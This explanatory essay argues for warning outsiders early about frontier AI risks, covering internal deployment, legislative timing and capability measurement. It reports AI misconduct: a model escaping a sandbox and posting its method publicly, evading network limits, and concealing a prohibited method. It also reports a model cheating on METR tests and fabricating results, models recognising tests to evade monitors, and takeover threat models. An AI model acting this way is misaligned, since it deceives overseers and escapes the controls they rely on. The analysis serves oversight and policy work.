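# Warning legislators, the public, academics and the press about frontier AI risks before a company reaches AGI

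## What is known inside AI companies that outsiders cannot see?

Early warning about frontier AI means telling people outside the AI companies about signs of danger in new models before a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Strictly defined, AGI is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that make them. Staff at these companies find out what each new model can do and how it goes wrong before almost anyone else can use it. Most outsiders know only what the company has published or what has leaked.

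### From training to release

A company usually uses a new model internally for weeks or months, testing and revising it, before deciding on a public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it publicly. Anthropic later published a system card, a report of more than 240 pages on the model's tests and safeguards, which makes it possible to reconstruct who saw what and when.

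A model picks up its general abilities by training on a vast body of text from the internet and other sources, and further training shapes it into an assistant. Along the way, engineers save copies, called snapshots, and test them. They also test a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide some of what the model can do. The company's own researchers see the results first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early results already suggested very strong general capabilities. Staff also used an older model to summarise several hundred thousand records of the new model's behaviour in training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions and reach the internet. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, and used the access to download data that let it take a shortcut through the task.

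With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start using a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. This time it limited access to a small group for 24 hours while teams from security, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and alignment (the effort to make models do what their developers intend) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company. Security specialists also pressed the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it refused. The teams found no sign of coherent hostile goals. Research leaders reviewed their recommendation, and the first early version went into general use inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026.

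This stage is internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, often with more permissions and less supervision than they had given earlier models. A small group of outsiders also saw it, including government organisations, some pilot users, and two research groups that measure AI capabilities, METR and Epoch AI. Everyone else could still see only the previous model. The most capable model discussed in Anthropic's most recent risk report (a document in which a company argues how large the risk from its models is) was Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview clearly surpassed.

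The public learned of the model by accident, through a data leak that *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March, 30 days into internal use. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. It then gave the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work and decided against a general release. Its safety policy did not require that decision, according to a footnote in the card.

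Companies do not always publish safety documentation when they release a model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some models are never released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts these as internal use, along with in-house versions of public models when those versions have stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. So a company may have a more powerful in-house version of a model that millions of people use.

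A company's unreleased models may also matter to people outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies use their best models to speed up the research that produces the next ones, so choices that no outsider can examine determine which products exist a year later. Outsiders also have little to compare because, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. Much of the detail about Mythos Preview is probably public only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

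### Three kinds of warning sign

A warning sign is an observation that gives reason to expect serious harm from a model or its successors. It may concern what a model can do, what it does against instructions, or how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mythos Preview provided an example of each.

Mythos Preview's dangerous capability was hacking. With little human steering, it found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases turned them into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could do it reliably, though in a test setup without some of the browser's normal defences. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no frontier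 model had done before. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed on a second simulation built around industrial control equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed computer environment). The danger is in what a person could do with the model, since none of these findings involve misconduct by the model itself.

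In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It escaped and emailed the researcher, but it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another case, the model got the answer to a question by a prohibited method and wrote in its reasoning that its final answer should not look too accurate. Such concealment turned up in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case of it in the final version.

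Anthropic interprets these incidents as reckless attempts to finish a task, with no hidden goal behind them, and rates the final model as its best-aligned so far. That may well be right. It is more worrying that the 24-hour review missed the worst behaviours, which emerged only once staff were using the model for real work under monitoring. There were a few dozen significant incidents of this sort, and Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions. Companies therefore discover a good deal of a model's bad behaviour during internal deployment rather than before it, while outsiders have no view of the model.

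The third kind of sign, a rate of change, is the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. It then fits one straight line to the scores over time before a chosen point and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A result of 2 would mean that capability rose twice as fast after that point as before it. With Mythos Preview included, the result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the point chosen, with large error bars. Technical staff also estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI.

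Despite those numbers, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's danger threshold, which is roughly AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Outsiders can inspect part of the argument, which is that research also needs computing power, so a fourfold gain in individual productivity yields much less than a fourfold gain in progress. The company puts the overall effect below 2×, and estimates that reaching 2× this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it saw. The other part rests on interviews in which the people involved traced the recent gains to human research. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to back up in public, because the details are sensitive. Some external reviewers saw more, but everyone else has to take this evidence on trust. Anthropic is also less confident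 in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

### Who could act on a warning

Legislators can pass laws and compel executives to testify, but to do either well they need to know what to ask about. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, AI governance researchers quoted in Transformer, argue that deliberative regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what companies are building.

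Academics can check a company's claims if it publishes enough information. An independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's biological-risk tests for an earlier model, o1-preview, could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk", and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. The review left that question open, but it usefully showed that the published tests could not support a confident answer.

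Journalists can investigate and publish without the company's consent. Nolan's report revealed Mythos Preview 12 days before Anthropic announced it. A story like this can establish that a model exists and get the company to confirm it, but the full test results came only with the system card. The public can vote, press for action and prepare. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, wants companies to disclose a new capability soon after they notice it so that people can prepare.

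### Why "before AGI" is not a date

AGI is not a useful deadline because people can't tell when it has been reached. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists four incompatible definitions now in use. OpenAI's is based on economic value, DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic's on the acceleration of research, and the researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns. The commentary also traces the history of the term, which the physicist Mark Gubrud used in 1997 to almost no notice. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently proposed it as a book title.

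When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment but now said it had come in bits and pieces. It also reported that OpenAI used to define AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives a looser definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans, which a model could meet while still failing at plenty of paid work.

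Part of the case for Astra was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI published a quotation from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, saying that Astra had reached human parity on it. The score depended heavily on the software connecting the model to the games. Astra got 62.7% through the standard interface, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% through one that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has this ability, because the games, unlike the world, are closed-ended. According to The Next Web (2026), the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher,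 told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and, Fortune (2026) noted, asked whether he had a financial incentive, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang had already claimed AGI in March of that year, when he accepted a podcaster's definition, an AI that could build a technology business worth $1 billion, and said "I think we've achieved AGI". Critics can also change what counts as AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of Marcus's requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

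Newer models have not made it easier to tell where AGI begins. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which an OpenAI researcher described as surpassing top human intelligence "in some domains". The blogger thezvi judged in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. If abilities keep developing this unevenly, there may never be a day when most observers agree that AGI has begun.

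A duty to warn "before AGI" would leave the deadline to whoever defines the word, and several of the people defining it have money at stake. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a clause that AGI would trigger, but the companies have since replaced it with a fixed term, according to Huxiu. A legal duty similarly needs a measurable trigger that does not depend on anyone's theory of intelligence. It is hard to decide which measurements would be good enough, but usable candidates exist. OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, whereas identifying the first day of internal use takes hardly any judgement. For Mythos Preview it was 24 February, and Anthropic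 could have told a regulator the same day.

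## Why would it matter that outsiders learn of the risks early?

A regulator who had heard about Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 would have had six weeks' start on the public. Whether that would have been worth much depends on an argument about timing:

1. The most dangerous period of AI development may begin inside a company, while outsiders are still using older models.
2. Legislatures, regulators and other institutions need time to act, usually months or years.
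3. They act only on what they know.
4. So if they learn of a danger late, they will have few options left by the time it becomes serious.

Almost nobody disputes that legislation is slow. Most of the writing on the subject is about a much more speculative claim, that the danger will begin where outsiders can't see it.

### Danger behind closed doors

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, makes the most direct case for informing outsiders early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it and leads this small group of forecasters, sees a good chance that a company will train AGI by the end of the decade. He guesses that three to nine months usually pass between a company first having a new capability and announcing it. He expects the gap to widen as the stakes rise, because executives would fear a public backlash, competitors and government intervention.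 Kokotajlo compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off their money.

Secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the new system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which developers have a chance to fix when they find them, from failures that lead a system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few failures of this second kind. Even one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than the people overseeing it and has wide access to the company's computers.

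Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that its owners believe is aligned. He bases this forecast on general reasoning, not measurements. In a footnote he gives rough probabilities for the outcomes, but they add up to 95% and he doesn't define two of the categories, so they shouldn't carry much weight.

Kokotajlo's other worry, concentration of power, applies even if the system does exactly what its owners want. They could ask it to help them take over the government, or to help them avoid being taken to court over risks they took earlier. He expects the company to tell the White House about the project, because a president who already knows will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Congress, most scientists and the public would still not know about it.

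AI Futures Project proposes a public promise by chief executives not to train AGI in secret, backed by reporting rules. Once a company's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, it would publish its best internal results. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally, and publish a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for public comment. Kokotajlo thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand researchers would be a few hundred times the few dozen he expects inside the company, though most would know the system less well. He says he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in the recommendations.

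*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion from commercial incentives. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company may gain more from using its best model to build the next one than from selling access to it. Selling access would also give competitors the same tool. Companies might therefore release less, and some models might only ever be used internally. Outsiders currently follow AI progress largely by using the products, so they would lose their main source of information just as progress sped up. The paper warns that it may soon be too late to set policy on internal deployment.

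The evidence for such a shift was thin in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech system, more than a year before offering it to the public. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. These cases show that companies sometimes delay releases, but they don't show that companies intend to stop selling their models. In 2026 Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its "critical" rating for cybersecurity.

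The Apollo paper also gives an example of how much automated research might speed up progress. In the example, algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so training an equally good model a year later takes a third of the computing power. Automated research then raises the improvement to ninefold a year. An ordinary year's progress would take half a year at that rate, because 9^(1/2) = 3. This doubles the rate of progress, rather than tripling it as Stix and colleagues say. If the rate tripled, algorithms would improve 27-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3), and an ordinary year's progress would take four months.

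The corrected version is close to Anthropic's danger threshold, and the company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold. If a later model does cross it, outsiders may see little sign of it, because better algorithms don't require new data centres.

It is plausible that the most dangerous period will begin inside a company, but nobody has established this. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a model's worst behaviour can first appear during internal use, since that is the only time Mythos Preview's worst behaviour emerged.

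### How much changes while a law is written

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on frontier AI, passed quickly by the standards of legislation. It was introduced on 7 January 2025 and signed on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) confirms the signing date. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 359 days after its introduction, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

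The European Union's AI Act took far longer. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than 51 months later. The original proposal had no rules for such models. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, during the negotiations.

Progress in the technology in the meantime can be measured by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. If the time horizon doubles every four months, roughly the pace that several estimates gave in 2026, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/4) over T months, which is 8 in 12 months and about 23 in 18. At that pace, if the best model could complete a one-hour task when a legislator introduced a bill like SB 53, the best model when the law took effect could complete a task that takes a full workday.

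The pace might well be slower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks grew a little more than threefold in that year. The table compares the two rates.

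| Interval | Length | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if horizons triple every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from internal use to system card | 42 days | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Typical gap from capability to announcement, as guessed by AI Futures Project | 3–9 months | 1.7–4.8× | 1.3–2.3× |
| SB 53, from introduction to effect | 359 days | 7.7× | 2.9× |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to rules for general-purpose models | 51 months | over 7,000× | about 110× |

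The bottom row is not a forecast, since few trends of this kind continue unchanged for four years. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. But even at the slower rate, if legislators base a law on the models they can see today, those models will be long out of date by the time the law is finished.

The table also weakens the simplest argument for early warning, because much more changes while legislators are writing a law than between a company's discovery and its announcement. If California legislators had learned of Mythos Preview on the first day of internal use and had immediately introduced a bill that moved as fast as SB 53, the law would have taken effect in mid-February 2027. If they had introduced it when the system card was published, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027. Several newer models would probably have come out by either date.

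Six weeks of warning is more useful to people who can act within that time. A regulator that already has the power to demand safeguards could demand them, and software makers could look for the flaws that a new model is about to make easy to find. Early disclosure is therefore most useful where the necessary laws and institutions already exist. Where they don't, legislators need to know a year or more ahead what the next few models are likely to be able to do, and news of one finished model is a poor substitute.

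### When a warning leads to a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments neglect a problem for years and then act on it within months. He described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream is whatever officials currently think needs attention. The policy stream is the proposals specialists have been working on, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream is the public mood, election results and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics changes. The window usually closes quickly, and a law is likely only if somebody joins all three streams before it does.

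California's law fits this account fairly well. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, he then convened a working group of academics, and SB 53 was an attempt to implement their recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) published those recommendations on 17 June 2025, and Newsom signed the law 104 days later. It could happen that fast because a bill was already before the legislature and people had had a year to argue about its predecessor. California took nearly 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to get a frontier AI law into effect, and most of that time went on preparation, which is consistent with Kingdon's account.

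A warning from an AI company mainly adds to the problem stream. It can make officials pay attention, but if no workable proposal exists yet, their attention will probably fade before anyone drafts one.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the events that open policy windows, such as oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so people have little chance to play it down in advance. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

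The warning signs in Mythos Preview mostly fail Birkland's test. They caused little known harm, and Anthropic knew about them weeks before the public and chose how to describe them. Even if Anthropic distorted nothing, a disturbing incident will attract less attention as a few paragraphs in a 240-page document than as news that reaches everyone at once. Prompt disclosure would at least shorten the delay between insiders and outsiders learning of an incident. But a near miss would still not have the effect of a disaster such as an oil spill, and some near misses would still go unnoticed.

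David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act on weak evidence, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

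Early disclosure could reduce this dilemma but can't solve it, because some of the missing evidence doesn't exist anywhere. Researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so companies have no explanation to disclose. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers do know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and much of this never reaches policymakers. The dilemma is therefore partly a result of companies' choices, and disclosure could ease that part without any scientific progress.

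Institutions can act on guesses, but their guesses get worse the further they are from the technology. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage, and they defend the use of models and simulations as evidence for policy. The European Commission wrote its AI Act without waiting for a disaster. But legislators can't easily tell what to regulate without inside information. The Commission's first draft dealt with AI systems according to their intended use, and had nothing on the general-purpose models that soon became the main concern.

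### Two industries that kept quiet

Bommasani and colleagues look at two industries that knew more about the harm they caused than they admitted. By the early 1950s, independent researchers had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But one executive stated that "doubt is our product", and in public the companies emphasised uncertainty and called for more studies.

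The first federal regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that warning instead of a stronger one, and South Dakota had considered a skull and crossbones. Much of what the companies knew came out only through lawsuits. These led to a 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, which required the companies to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over the next 25 years.

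The oil industry was warned in 1968, when a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. The report described a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. An engineer from Stanford also warned the Institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published an optimistic booklet about the future of fossil fuels.

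These histories are weaker evidence for early disclosure than they may appear. The evidence against smoking was public from the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. The companies withheld mainly the fact that they agreed with the outside scientists. If they had admitted this in 1954 or 1980, the public controversy would have been much harder to sustain, and regulation might well have come sooner, but we can't know by how much.

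Outsiders depend more heavily on AI companies than they did on tobacco companies. Epidemiologists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model without the developer's help. Building a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a company that kept quiet about a model would be withholding the only evidence there was. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. The incentive to keep quiet is similar, but AI companies' behaviour so far is more mixed. Anthropic, for example, published a long account of its own model's misconduct when no lawsuit had forced it to.

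Some industries have to disclose information about their products before selling them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of drug companies, which must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, when a drug's risks are least well understood. Early oversight is easier to justify for drugs because trials involve risks to human volunteers, but the example shows that an industry can survive oversight before its products are ready.

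### Objections to the argument

AI progress may be gradual enough for anyone to follow. Stix and colleagues accept that it has been publicly visible and relatively predictable for the past decade. By 2026 an attentive legislator could tell without a leak that models were getting better at hacking. On this view, early disclosure would only add details.

But outsiders see progress only when a company releases a model. If a company releases one every six months and its internal progress doubles in speed, each release will contain what used to be a year's improvement. Progress that is smooth inside the company could therefore look like a series of jumps from outside. The objection is also much stronger for capabilities than for conduct. Someone who had carefully extrapolated benchmark scores might have predicted how well Mythos Preview would find software flaws, but they could not have predicted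 from any trend that it would post the details of its escape from a sandbox on public websites.

Others doubt that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, could happen in secret. A company attempting this would need a lot of electricity and huge data centres, which show up in satellite photographs. It would also need investors, who like to see customers. Hundreds of employees might notice, and rivals would probably be close behind. Kokotajlo concedes in an essay for AI Futures Project that secrecy might be impossible if training AGI required learning from millions of customer interactions.

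Most of these objections have reasonable answers. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or running research. A company could keep selling older models to raise money. If AI did most of the research, far fewer employees would need to know what was going on. Complete secrecy would still be unlikely to last many months, given how soon Mythos Preview leaked.

The timing argument doesn't depend on complete secrecy. The leak did not reveal how much Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. A company could double its pace of research while everyone knew it had an impressive new model.

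A more practical worry is that early rules may fit the wrong risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a case where this has already caused trouble. Some governance schemes decide which models to cover by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model is answering, which such a threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue for acting early, but that history also supports this objection. The internet's designers chose protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, and the resulting security problems have lasted for decades. Bad early rules could be just as hard to get rid of.

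This is a good reason for governments to be careful about how they act on early knowledge, but a weak reason to deny them that knowledge. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and a duty to report is usually easier to reverse than a ban or a licensing system. It also produces the information needed to write better rules later. SB 53 went in this direction. The California State Assembly analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". But if the danger arrives before the better rules do, even accurate reports will have done little to stop it.

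Finally, people may learn of a risk and do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of computer security, where hardly anything was secret. A 1976 journal article documented 339 computer crimes from a single year and argued that most operating systems were so complex and disorganised that they were very difficult to secure. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program, intending to count the machines on the internet. It compromised 5–10% of them within a day, and the *New York Times* covered it. The authorities prosecuted Morris but did not undertake structural reforms, and the weaknesses his program had exploited were still there after the case ended.

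Policymakers had twelve years between that article and the worm, so a lack of time can't be the explanation. Whether the warnings of 2026 fared any better is an empirical question. Early warning gives institutions a chance to act, and they may waste it. That lowers the value of disclosure, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't make ignorance more useful. A legislature that has been warned has to decide what to do, and if it decides to do nothing, voters can at least find out.

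## What evidence would outsiders need?

A company holds six main kinds of evidence about the dangers of a new model: tests of what the model can do, measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, records of incidents, data on safeguards, its own assessment of the risk, and its forecasts. Outsiders can produce very little of this themselves. To use it, they need each result and enough detail to judge whether the company has interpreted it correctly.

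### Tests of what a model can do

In a capability test, someone gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. The company's staff run the first tests, and outside groups such as METR sometimes run more before release. Success is strong evidence that the model has a capability. A model that breaks into a test network, for example, can probably break into similar networks elsewhere. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, more tools or more time.

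Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that today's systems owe their capabilities to the model, the computing power it can use and its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Testing the model alone can therefore miss much of what a system can do, and ARI recommended that the government review developers rather than individual models. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference scaffolding can make. Computing power may matter even more. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

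Tests of public models also miss models the company hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and identified them to METR by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

Tests also stop showing which models are more capable once every new model gets nearly full marks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark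 by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

To check a capability test, outsiders need to know which version of the model the company tested, which tools and how much computing power the model had, how many attempts it got, and whether its safeguards were on. They also need some of the transcripts, because a score doesn't show how the model got its answers. This mattered a great deal when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

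### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, recorded how consistently it finished each one, and estimated the time horizon from the results. Task length is measured in human working time, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can run unattended for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

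GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

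| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The way testers score cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. The first rule puts the horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two put it above. Few of METR's tasks are very long, so a few disputed results can change the estimate substantially. When METR discarded the cheating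 attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval for the horizon runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A legislator would be wrong to quote the highest as proof of a huge leap, or the lowest as proof that the model was no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which had a similar score. METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is probably right, though it rests partly on the developer's own figures.

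The finding that the model cheated is firmer than any of the time horizon estimates. OpenAI also admits in its system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it and the company reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would catch something worse. METR would be more worried if later models cheated much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If the cheating rate falls next year, legislators should therefore ask why before taking comfort.

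### When a model recognises a test

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about its test environment. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, or hide an ability by failing on purpose.

A clean test result can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous tendency, and that a test detects it in 90% of those models, with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability that a model has the tendency from 10% to about 1%. If most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it detects only 30% of them, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and a large part of the problem is that nobody knows the real detection rates.

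Testers have two partial remedies. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI gave METR the raw version, and OpenAI avoids training the model to make this reasoning look good because that would teach the model to conceal its intentions. Testers can also compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in actual use, as Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview did, but only the company has the data from actual use. METR concludes that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model has simply become better at evading the monitors.

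### How much of the research AI does

The more AI contributes to AI research, the faster the next models may arrive. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal this effect and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient and that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases.

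*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes better metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them, and what share of a company's research spending goes to capital such as computers. If a company's output kept growing while its spending shifted from salaries to computing, that would suggest AI was replacing human researchers. An auditor could check the spending figures against the accounts, which makes them harder to distort than an employee's impression.

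In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one employee is not an equal gain for the company.

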